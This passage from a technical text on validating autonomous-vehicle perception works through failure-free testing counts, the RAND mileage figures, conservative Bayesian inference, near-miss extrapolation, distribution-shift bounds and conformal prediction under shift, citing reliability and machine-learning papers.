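Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small r the logarithm of 1 − r is almost exactly −r. The number of failure-free encounters is therefore about

n = 3 ÷ r

For the invented criterion of one failure in 1,000 encounters, that makes 3,000 encounters.

Statisticians describe the result as "95% confidence", meaning that a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This is different from a 95% probability that the detector's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

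The test is also hard on good detectors. One that fails in 1 encounter out of 2,000 is twice as good as it needs to be, but it gets through 3,000 encounters without a failure only 22% of the time. Engineers can give it a better chance by allowing some failures in a longer test:

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed to support 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a detector with 1 in 2,000 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
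| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 77% |

They have to choose the row in advance. If they start with the first row and move down one each time the detector fails, a bad detector gets several attempts, and its chance of passing rises above 5%.

### Road deaths and the RAND figures

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied this reasoning to automated cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

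This is a lower bound, since it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average over that distance. Kalra and Paddock therefore asked two further questions, and repeated all three for injuries and crashes:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
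| No failures, and so a rate no worse than the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All three rows use 95% confidence. The last also requires an 80% chance of detecting that the fleet is 20% better than human drivers, if it really is. In the second row, the precision of the estimate depends more on the number of failures than on the distance driven. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 failures, so 96 people would have to die before the death rate was known that precisely. If the cars were only 5% better than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

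Software specialists still argue about this calculation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a mailing-list reply by Lorenzo Strigini, who has worked on the problem since the early 1990s. Strigini points out that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same, and he considers its conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident.

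### The limits that aviation met first

Aviation had the same problem two decades earlier with handwritten software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, which is more than a million years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would take about 114 years on average to produce one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

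Another way to estimate the failure rate is to find and repair bugs, plot how the rate falls, and extend the line. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the failure probabilities reaches the one-in-a-billion target after the 23rd repair. But at ten inputs a second, the program would have to run for about 340,000 years before the 23rd bug appeared. A system that receives only one input a day could reach the same target in 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A camera-based detector has to process many images a second, so it can't be treated as a slow system.

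In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used failure data from a command and control system to show that debugging has diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the system. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

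Readers later credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, typically one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), rejects this reading. The limit varies with the system and the evidence that engineers can collect about it, and cheap computing has extended it by letting them simulate very long tests. These simulations raise other doubts, such as whether the simulated test equipment is right and whether the program that marks each answer as correct or incorrect can be trusted.

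### A formula without a term for complexity

The number of encounters the rule requires, 3 ÷ r, does not depend on the task, the environment or the network. It is 3,000 for both the aisle and the city, just as it would take 3,000 draws from a bag of marbles to support the claim that fewer than one in a thousand is black. If a detector really did get through 3,000 randomly drawn city encounters without a failure, its developers could make the claim with the same confidence as for the aisle, however odd city streets are and however little anyone understands the network.

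Complexity makes it harder to meet the rule's conditions, one of which is that the test encounters come from the true operational profile. In the city of the earlier example, where a tenth of encounters involve someone half-hidden, the detector fails about 21 times in 10,000, twice the permitted rate. It would pass a test of 3,000 encounters drawn from the city's true profile only 0.2% of the time. If the test team instead records mostly on wide, tidy streets, where one encounter in a hundred involves someone half-hidden, the same detector passes 41% of the time. The team would still report 95% confidence after a pass, and could not detect the mistake from its results.

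The aisle operator can avoid this by logging every encounter for a few weeks, which gives a sample of actual use. A city developer has no list of all future encounters to sample from. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine the operational profile with evidence on robustness to estimate the probability that a random input is misclassified. They knew then of only two earlier works on testing learned components that took the profile into account, although such testing was long established for conventional software.

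The second difficulty is estimating failure rates in particular conditions. A detector that fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters overall may still fail often in snow, if snow is rare. If a condition makes up one encounter in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 encounters contains about three examples of it. Even if the detector succeeds in all three, the data support only the claim that it fails less than 63% of the time in that condition.

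A regulator may therefore want the same claim for each of ten conditions, such as night, rain, glare and crowds. That takes 3,000 encounters per condition, or 30,000 in total. To have 95% confidence that all ten claims hold, the engineers need about 5,300 per condition. If the rarest condition occurs in one encounter in 1,000 and they wait for it to occur naturally, they need three million encounters to collect 3,000 in that condition.

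Requiring a separate failure-free sample for each condition affects good detectors most. A detector that fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 74% chance of completing one sample of 3,000 encounters without a failure, but only a 5% chance of completing all ten. Allowing some failures improves these chances but makes every sample longer. A fenced aisle may have two or three conditions worth a separate claim, whereas a city has more than anyone can list, as the scenario counts showed.

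Third, the system or its surroundings may change during the count. Suppose a detector handles 2,800 encounters without failing, receives an update, and handles 200 more without failing, and its developers count all 3,000 together. If the update has raised the failure rate to 1 in 200, five times the limit, the new version still has a 37% chance of getting through its 200 encounters without failing. Those 200 encounters alone support only the claim that it fails less than once in 67.

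At two million miles a week, a robotaxi company that released new software every month would collect about nine million miles per version, a thirtieth of what the claim about deaths requires. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adds that a fatal crash may force a redesign, which could make the earlier data on fatalities obsolete. A developer can leave the software unchanged so that the miles keep adding up, but then has to leave known faults in place.

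The encounters may also not be independent. If the 3,000 aisle encounters come from 30 workers who each walk past 100 times in the same clothes, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent encounters, and 30 successes only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

### Starting from what engineers already know

The 3 ÷ r rule uses only the count. Before the first test drive, engineers usually also have simulation results, and perhaps a simple backup that stops the vehicle and that they have verified by conventional means. Bayesian inference can take such knowledge into account. It starts from a prior, a distribution that shows how plausible each possible failure rate seemed before testing, and updates it with the test results. But with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which hardly anyone can justify.

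Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only the parts of the prior that engineers can defend, and assumes the worst about the rest. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use it to answer RAND's first question. In their example, the steps are these:

1. The engineers choose a goal ε of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, which is a hundred times better than human drivers in 2013. They are 90% confident, before any road test, that the car meets it. This prior confidence is θ.
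2. They choose the claim they want to make, which is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, with a rate p of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
3. They consider every prior that puts 90% of its weight at or below the goal. There are infinitely many.
4. Among these, they find the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after n miles without a death. It puts the 90% exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the other 10% just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible.
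5. They apply Bayes' rule to these two points.

The last step gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for n gives, very nearly,

n = ln[ 19(1 − θ) ÷ θ ] ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues report the results for 10% and 90%, and the other two rows follow from the same formula:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
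| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

A prior confidence of 90% cuts RAND's figure by three quarters, whereas 10% makes it considerably larger. The last row looks absurd but is consistent, since someone who is already 95% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver has no need of a test to be 95% confident that it is as safe as one. (CBI's 95% is a degree of belief, unlike the 95% in the 3 ÷ r rule, so the two sets of miles answer slightly different questions.)

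The formula has no term for complexity either, but complexity affects how well a value of θ can be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving θ from records of similar systems, by finding what share of those that passed the same checks later proved free of dangerous faults. Such records may well exist for a slow vehicle with a conventional emergency stop. If θ is 90% for a goal of one failure in 10,000, the vehicle needs only about 830 failure-free trials to support a rate of 1 in 1,000, instead of 3,000. Nobody has a comparable history for driverless cars in cities, and a developer who simply asserts 90% is assuming much of what the argument is supposed to show.

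CBI requires far more driving once there have been deaths. After 43 deaths, the number RAND's analysis would predict for a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, classical statistics requires about 5 billion miles to support that claim and CBI requires about 79 billion. Software updates can also add to the miles required. If developers replace a version that has driven the 69 million miles and are certain that the new one is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because their strong belief was about the old version and they lack that confidence in the new one.

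### Records that don't distinguish kinds of failure

A method that is conservative by design can still produce dangerously optimistic results if the failure log omits detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by not intervening when it should (a miss). Some logs record which type of failure occurred, while others record only that the monitor failed.

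While the monitor has no failures, it doesn't matter whether the log records the kind of failure. In the paper's example, an assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in 10 billion decisions, and it then works correctly about 900 billion times before failing once. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor needs around 10 billion further successes to regain 95% confidence in the original claim, compared with about 10 trillion if the log identifies the kind of failure.

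Recording whether a failure was a miss or a false alarm can increase the amount of further testing needed. In a smaller invented example, an assessor believes that a good monitor fails in total once in 10,000 decisions. A sceptic may add that nearly all of those failures could be false alarms, with misses occurring only once in a million decisions. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the assessor knows only that an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has happened, which is easy to reconcile with a good monitor. A recorded miss would be a hundred times less likely in a good monitor, so it gives the assessor more reason to suspect that the monitor isn't good. In the paper, a finite number of later successes can restore confidence only if the assessor can rule out the possibility that either kind of failure is practically impossible in a good monitor.

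When the log doesn't record the failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible split of the failures and using the worst result. Recording the types can be hard. If the warehouse vehicle brakes and the worker walks on unharmed, deciding whether it was a false alarm requires somebody to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. Salako and Muhammad's figures are illustrations, not measurements of a real monitor.

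In a worst-case analysis where the assessor doubts that the trials are independent, confidence in the monitor first grows with each success. But beyond some point, a longer failure-free record lowers it, eventually towards zero, because a very long run of successes starts to suggest that conditions have stayed easy. The decline starts later if the assessor's doubt is small.

### Doubtful labels and doubtful samples

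The calculations so far assume that we know which trials were failures. In a large image test, identifying failures depends on human labels, and the sample may not represent real road conditions. Subjective logic, a formal method for calculating with incomplete trust, is one way to include these doubts. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 100%.

In an invented example, a detector that must reach 98% recall finds 9,950 of 10,000 people, a recall of 99.5%. The raw opinion is 99.5% belief and 0.5% disbelief, with almost nothing uncommitted. The reviewer then assigns 99% trust to the labels and 98% to the choice of images, or about 97% combined, and multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.97. Belief falls to 96.5%, disbelief stays at roughly 0.5%, and the remaining 3% becomes uncommitted. If half of the uncommitted part is counted as belief, the expected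 recall is 98.0%, which just meets the requirement. If none of it is, the expected recall is 96.5%, which is too low.

Testing on a million images instead of 10,000 would leave the uncommitted part at 3%, because it comes from doubts about the labels and sampling. Auditing the labels would reduce it. The weak point is that the 98% and 99% are judgements, and a reviewer who chose 99.9% for both would pass the detector comfortably. The calculation is perhaps most useful for showing how much trust in the labels and sampling the conclusion needs.

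### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Since crashes are rare, developers would like to learn from events that happen more often. Extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from ordinary ones, provides a way. Suppose the shuttle has 100,000 encounters and comes within a metre of a person in 200 of them. For a wide class of distributions, the share of these near misses that go at least a distance y beyond the one-metre mark is approximately

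(1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ and the shape ξ come from fitting the curve to the 200 distances. A collision is a near miss that goes a full metre beyond the mark. With σ at 20 centimetres, the estimate depends strongly on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Estimated collision rate |
| --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 1 in 510,000 encounters |
| 0 (the limiting case) | 1 in 74,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 29,000 |

Two hundred near misses are too few to distinguish reliably between these shapes, so the extrapolation gives a wide range of possible crash rates. A more basic problem is that the method treats crashes as an extreme form of near misses. That may be reasonable when a vehicle brakes slightly too late, but not when the detector never finds a person, because the vehicle then doesn't slow down at all. Such a failure may not be preceded by increasingly close passes. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that software fails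 because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes too great.

Disengagements, the moments when a human test driver takes over, are another substitute. Zhao and colleagues fitted several forecasting models to 51 months of Waymo's public test records. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests, but warn against treating a falling rate of disengagements as evidence of safety. Drivers who trust an improving car may take over less readily when they should, and a company that wants a low rate can discourage them from taking over.

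### What a fleet's crash record can support

Early fleets had driven too few miles for any serious comparison with human drivers. Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes, two of which caused an injury. Two injury crashes over that distance are compatible with any rate from about 19 to 556 per 100 million miles, a range that includes the human rate of 77 reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock cite a study that found the fleet might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but its data could not support a conclusion about injuries or deaths.

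By July 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives a rough idea of what a record of that size can show, again with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success:

| Outcome | Expected in 100 million miles at the human rate | Smallest improvement that the record would probably reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 16% |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 25% |
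| Deaths | 1.09 | None |

The last entry holds even for a perfect record, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. At two million miles a week, the total would reach 275 million miles in early 2027, or sooner if the fleet grew. Even then, the claim about deaths would hold only if nobody had died and the updates made in the meantime had changed nothing important.

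The figures for human drivers in the table are national averages for 2013 and serve only to show the sample sizes. Choosing the right benchmark is difficult, and the choice can reverse the result. Kalra and Paddock quote estimates that police records miss many crashes, and that the true rate may be 382 crashes per 100 million miles rather than 190. Suppose a robotaxi company logs every scrape and records 250 crashes over the same distance. Its fleet would look 32% worse than human drivers if the benchmark were 190, and 35% better if it were 382.

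How crashes are counted matters just as much. If two cars each drive a million miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in two million miles, but each car has had one crash in one million. A fleet that compares its rate of crash involvement with the crash rate on all roads therefore looks worse than it is. Other comparisons can make a fleet look better than it is. National figures include motorcycles, whose death rate is about twenty times the average, so they are easier for a fleet of cars to beat than figures for cars alone. The benchmark also depends on the year, since American deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

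A large fleet's record can thus support a claim about common outcomes, such as injuries and ordinary crashes, if the human figures come from the same kinds of road and use the same definitions. The claim covers the cities where the cars drove, weighted roughly by the miles in each. A company that has driven 80 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco and two million somewhere new can say little about the new place. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 1.5 reported injuries in those two million miles, and a fleet no safer than they are would have a 21% chance of causing none.

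Developers also get this evidence late. They could in principle collect it before carrying passengers, with a safety driver in every car. But at 25 miles per hour, they would have to pay safety drivers for 11 million hours to cover 275 million miles, and the drivers would prevent some of the failures that the developers need to count. Kalra and Paddock conclude that it may be impossible to establish safety before public use, even with better methods than test driving. They propose pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, and rules that regulators revise as results come in. A regulator who permits such a pilot has to rely on other evidence to judge that the first few million miles will be safe enough.

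## When the operating conditions differ from the test conditions

Most of that other evidence comes from somewhere else, such as a simulator, a test track or a city where the cars already drive. Even if the record there is good, the regulator has to judge how much it proves about the new place. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs or outcomes in development and in use, and it can also occur in a single place over time.

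### Three things that can change

The inputs can change while the correct output for any given input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, if the warehouse operator replaces the white lamps with dimmer yellow ones, the images will look different, but what counts as an image of a person will not change.

The frequency of outcomes can change, which is called label shift. Before Christmas, the warehouse takes on temporary staff, and the share of images with a person in them rises from 2% to 10%. If each person is as easy to recognise as before, the detector still misses the same share of people, but five times as many per hour.

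The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. Suppose staff used to hang spare vests on the racks, so a strip of reflective fabric between two pallets almost always meant an empty vest, and the network learned to ignore it. If the operator then moves the spare vests to a locker room, the same strip means that somebody is standing behind the pallets.

A real move usually combines all three changes. If the shuttle operator opens a second route in a seaside town, the light may be brighter, the pavements fuller and the shop entrances lined with mannequins. The operator can notice the new lighting from the images alone, and the detector's own counts will probably show the increase in people. The operator may be unable to detect the change with the vests until somebody checks what is behind the pallets.

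### The simplest bound

Let P be the distribution of encounters in testing and Q the distribution in use, where an encounter includes both what the camera records and what is really there. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over all events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

"The detector fails" is one of these events. If F stands for it, its probability can differ between testing and use by at most this distance, so

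Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q)

This bound holds for any detector and for all three kinds of change. Suppose the tested failure rate is one in a million and the distance is 0.001. The failure rate in use could then be as high as 0.001001, about a thousand times the tested rate. A distance of 0.001 would arise, for example, if one encounter in a thousand were of a kind that never occurred in testing. The bound covers the case where the detector fails in all of them.

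That is a worst case. If the detector fails in one in a hundred of the new encounters, its overall failure rate is about 11 in a million, and if it fails at the same rate in them as in the old ones, the overall rate doesn't change. The bound can be far above the true rate. In the earlier comparison, half-hidden people made up one encounter in 1,000 in the aisle and one in ten in the city. If nothing else differed, the distance would be 0.099, and the bound on the city failure rate from the aisle record would be almost 10%, about 47 times the true rate of 21 in 10,000.

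For very low failure rates, the operator would also have to know the distance very precisely. To keep the rate in use below two in a million, the distance must be below one in a million. By the 3 ÷ r rule, even showing with 95% confidence that new kinds of encounter are rarer than that would require three million encounters in the new place with no new kinds among them. The same three million encounters would be enough to test the detector there directly.

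### Reweighting the old tests

Engineers can do better if they know how the detector performs on each kind of encounter. The figure for the city is the average of the failure rates for visible and half-hidden people, weighted by their shares in the city. More generally, engineers can weight each test encounter by Q(x) ÷ P(x), which is how many times as common it is in the new place as in the old one. If only the inputs have changed, the resulting estimate is correct on average.

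A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose a test of 10,000 aisle encounters includes ten half-hidden people, each of whom counts 100 times in the estimate for the city. The detector misses one such person in 50, so there is an 82% chance that it finds all ten. The estimated miss rate for the city is then about 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is 21 in 10,000. If the detector misses one of the ten, the estimate is about 100 in 10,000, which is five times too high.

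Reweighting fails for situations that are absent from the test data. If nobody rode a horse through the warehouse during testing, P(x) is zero for riders and the weight is undefined. Reweighting the other encounters cannot show how the detector responds to a rider.

### What can be measured before deployment

The best-known bound of this kind replaces total variation with a distance that engineers can estimate from images. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for every classifier in a chosen class, such as all networks of a given design:

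new error ≤ old error + ½·D + 4·√[ (2d·log(2m) + log(2 ÷ δ)) ÷ m ] + λ

| Term | Meaning | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old error | How often the classifier is wrong in the old conditions | Labelled images from the old conditions |
| D | How different the two sets of images look to classifiers of this class | Unlabelled images from both |
| Square root | Allowance for estimating D from m images of each place | None beyond m and the class's capacity d |
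| λ | Errors of the best single classifier, old and new conditions added together | Labelled images from both |

Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate in the old place and at some rate in the new one. D is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs of classifiers. Engineers can approximate distances of this sort by training a classifier to tell images of the two places apart. If they train it badly, the places will look more alike than they are.

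The operator can therefore measure the old error and D before the vehicle makes its first trip. The square-root term needs no labels either, but it can be very large. The capacity d is the largest number of images that the class can label in every possible way. If d is 1,000, which is tiny for a deep network, the term is 0.68 with a million images from each place and 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 900 billion images. For safety purposes, the bound is therefore more useful for identifying what matters than for calculating a failure rate.

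Establishing λ requires labels from the new conditions. In the warehouse, any classifier must label a given strip of fabric as either a person or an empty vest, and that label will be wrong either before or after the vests move. If such strips appear in one image in 1,000 both before and after the move, λ is at least 0.001, however similar the two sets of images are. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some classifier does well under both sets of conditions, and state that otherwise there is no hope of learning a good one from the old data alone.

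### Why more unlabelled images are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no learning method can in general do without either of these terms. It considers three assumptions: that the images from the two places are similar (small D), that one classifier does well in both (small λ), and that the relation between image and right answer stays the same. Small D and small λ together are enough, but if either is missing, an unchanged relation doesn't make up for it. For every method that has no labels from the new place, there are then cases where, with a probability of at least one half, it will end up wrong at least half the time.

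One of their examples also shows reweighting backfire. In it, the detector receives a single number between 0 and 1 and reports a person whenever the number is below a threshold. In the old place, readings are spread evenly. Those below 0.7 mean a person, those from 0.7 to 0.9 mean nobody, and those above 0.9 mean a person again. The best threshold is 0.7, which is wrong only for the top tenth of readings. In the new place, all readings are above 0.9. Reweighting makes the training concentrate on that top tenth and raises the threshold to 1, so the detector always reports a person.

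Reweighting reduces the error from 100% to zero if high readings still indicate a person, but raises it from zero to 100% if they now indicate that nobody is there. The training data and the unlabelled readings are identical in both cases.

The second case technically satisfies the rule that the relation stays the same, though an engineer might object that it doesn't. In the proof, the old and new readings lie close together but never coincide, so no reading has two different answers. Camera images are similar, since the same image practically never occurs twice.

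According to *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner), the number of examples needed to adapt a model to new conditions grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions, although most of these examples can be unlabelled. Developers have tried to train deep networks whose internal features look the same under test and operating conditions. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the error is small under test conditions, but the network still fails under operating conditions.

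Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that adaptation works in practice, and nothing here implies that moving a detector usually goes badly. But a safety argument needs a reason to expect success in the particular place where the detector will operate, and unlabelled images can't provide one without an assumption that links that place to the original one.

### Conformal prediction and its condition

Developers can have the detector report an error margin with each answer instead of promising that the answer is correct. Conformal prediction turns a single answer into a set or range that contains the right answer with a stated frequency. Suppose engineers measure the true positions of 99 people, compare them with the positions the detector reports, and sort the 99 errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 18 centimetres, the next person will be within 18 centimetres of the reported position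 with a probability of at least 90%.

If the next person comes from the same distribution as the other 99, the network's error for that person is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This proof works for any network, however opaque, and the engineers don't need to know the distribution.

Conformal prediction is less suited to very rare failures. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a million with a finite margin, the engineers would need at least 999,999 labelled examples. The guarantee also holds only on average. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that achieves 90% coverage (the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right answer) because it has memorised 90% of the cases it will meet, but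 fails on all the others.

The condition is that the new example and the old ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out what happens when it fails. They give each old example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and prove that

loss of coverage ≤ (w₁·TV₁ + … + wₙ·TVₙ) ÷ (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

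TVᵢ is the total variation distance between the data and the same data with example i and the new example swapped. If the examples are independent, TVᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions that example i and the new example came from. An operator who expects gradual drift can therefore keep the loss small by giving recent examples more weight, but must choose the weights before seeing the data. On records of Australian electricity use, the ordinary method fell well below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

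Correia and Louizos (2025) show in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that when all the old examples come from one distribution, the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between that distribution and the new one. At a distance of 0.01, a margin with 99.9% coverage could drop to 98.9%, which is eleven times as many misses. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with a distance that compares only the distributions of error sizes and is often much smaller. In one of its examples, the older bound permits a loss of up to 200 percentage points, and so guarantees nothing, while the new one still supports 90% coverage.

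### Repairs and what they assume

Several recent methods try to restore the lost coverage, and they differ mainly in what they require from the new conditions. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses only unlabelled images, which the network labels provisionally. The method assumes a limit on how much the appearance of each class has changed, so people in the new place may look somewhat different, but not arbitrarily different.

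Correia and Louizos also need no labels. They calculate what the errors would look like in two cases, one where the network's probabilities are exactly right and one where its predictions carry no information. They assume that the real errors lie between the two and reweight the old examples accordingly. They found that this assumption held in most of their cases but can't guarantee it. They also advise checking first that conditions have changed, because otherwise the method can reduce coverage.

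Zhou and colleagues assume nothing about the kind of change but need a small labelled sample from the new conditions. They use part of the sample to train a second model that predicts where the original one is likely to be wrong, and the rest to set the margins. This method guarantees coverage on average, and in their experiments it also improved coverage for the difficult cases.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers a stricter requirement, that the stated coverage hold for every class separately. Without labels from the new conditions or an assumption about the change, a rule can guarantee this only by returning larger sets than necessary in some of the possible new conditions. At the extreme, a detector that always answers "person or no person" is never wrong, but it never rules out a person,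 so the vehicle never moves.

With labelled operating data, the method works for any change in conditions. For ten classes of road user, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, it needs at least 57 labelled examples per class to give a useful answer. For 99.9% coverage, it needs about 6,000 per class. If wheelchair users make up one encounter in 1,000, the operator would have to record about 57,000 encounters to find 57 of them, and about six million to find 6,000.

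### Losses that researchers have measured

Worst-case bounds don't show how much performance drops in ordinary use. In 2021, researchers released WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for shifts that occur naturally. Correia and Louizos cite it as evidence that such shifts are common. Their own experiments include iWildCam, a set of photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, where the shift is natural. They also use ImageNet-C, in which software adds noise, fog and other disturbances to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. They set the margins on 300 labelled examples from the old conditions, aimed for 90% coverage, and used 300 unlabelled examples from the new conditions for the repair:

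| Data | Coverage without repair | Labels per set | Coverage with repair | Labels per set | Labels per set at about 90%, using labelled data from the new conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | 79.6% | 24 | 88.2% | 46 | 52 |
| ImageNet-C, level 1 | 78.7% | 2.7 | 94.8% | 29 | 11 |
| ImageNet-C, level 3 | 58.7% | 3.3 | 93.5% | 123 | 80 |
| ImageNet-C, level 5 | 29.8% | 3.3 | 84.0% | 266 | 339 |

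On iWildCam, the share of misses was about 20%, double the intended 10%. Reweighting by estimated likelihood ratios, the standard method for covariate shift, barely helped, with 19.7% misses. Another published method increased the share to 32.3%.

The last column matters most for a vehicle. At level 5, even with labelled images from the new conditions, the sets would need to contain 339 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to include the right one 90% of the time. A repair can make the sets reflect how uncertain the network is, but it can't improve the network's recognition, so a vehicle that brakes whenever "person" is in the set would brake almost constantly.

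These figures come from image classifiers with a target of 90%, so they don't show what would happen to a failure rate of one in a million. Large pretrained models (foundation models) have learned from far more varied images and may degrade less in new conditions. An operator would have to measure that on labelled images from the operating site, as with a smaller network.

### Changes that the system causes

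Some changes occur because the system is in use, and the clearest example is a software update. An update leaves the encounters the same, so the total variation distance is zero, but it may completely change which encounters the detector fails in. A software update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault.

A similar bound works for updates. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two give different outputs, so

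new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of encounters with different outputs

Developers can measure how often the two versions' outputs differ without labels by running both on the same recordings. If the outputs differ in one encounter in 10,000, the failure rate has risen by at most that much. That bound is well below a criterion of one in 1,000, but it is too large to be useful for a criterion of one in a million. Replaying recordings also doesn't show how a different output would have changed the encounter. For example, the pedestrian might have acted differently if the new version had braked earlier.

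In Salako and Muhammad's model, every observation used as evidence must come from a stable operational profile and a fixed "operational slice". One of their examples is urban driving by day on dry roads at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. The same driving in a higher speed band counts as a different slice.

People also adapt to the system. Zhou and colleagues note that fraudsters keep changing their tactics to evade the detector, so the data shift almost as if an opponent had chosen them. Pedestrians who have learned that the shuttle always stops can unintentionally cause a similar shift.

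Suppose the shuttle fails in one in 1,000 encounters in which somebody steps out at close range, and in one in 100,000 of the rest. If close-range encounters rise from 1% to 10% of the total over a year, the overall failure rate rises from about 2 to 11 in 100,000, although neither the software nor the route has changed. These numbers are invented, but a good safety record could encourage people to step out closer, which would make the record out of date. Tests before the launch can't include this change, because nobody on the route has met the shuttle yet. People might just as well become more careful, so the operator has to keep measuring how close they step out.

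### How much an old record is worth

In practice, assessors tend either to carry the whole of an old record over to new conditions or to discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for something in between, using conservative Bayesian inference. The same car, with the same software, has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor starts with three beliefs:

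- With 80% confidence, the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios in winter.
- With 80% confidence, the same is true in summer.
- With 90% confidence, summer is no worse than winter.

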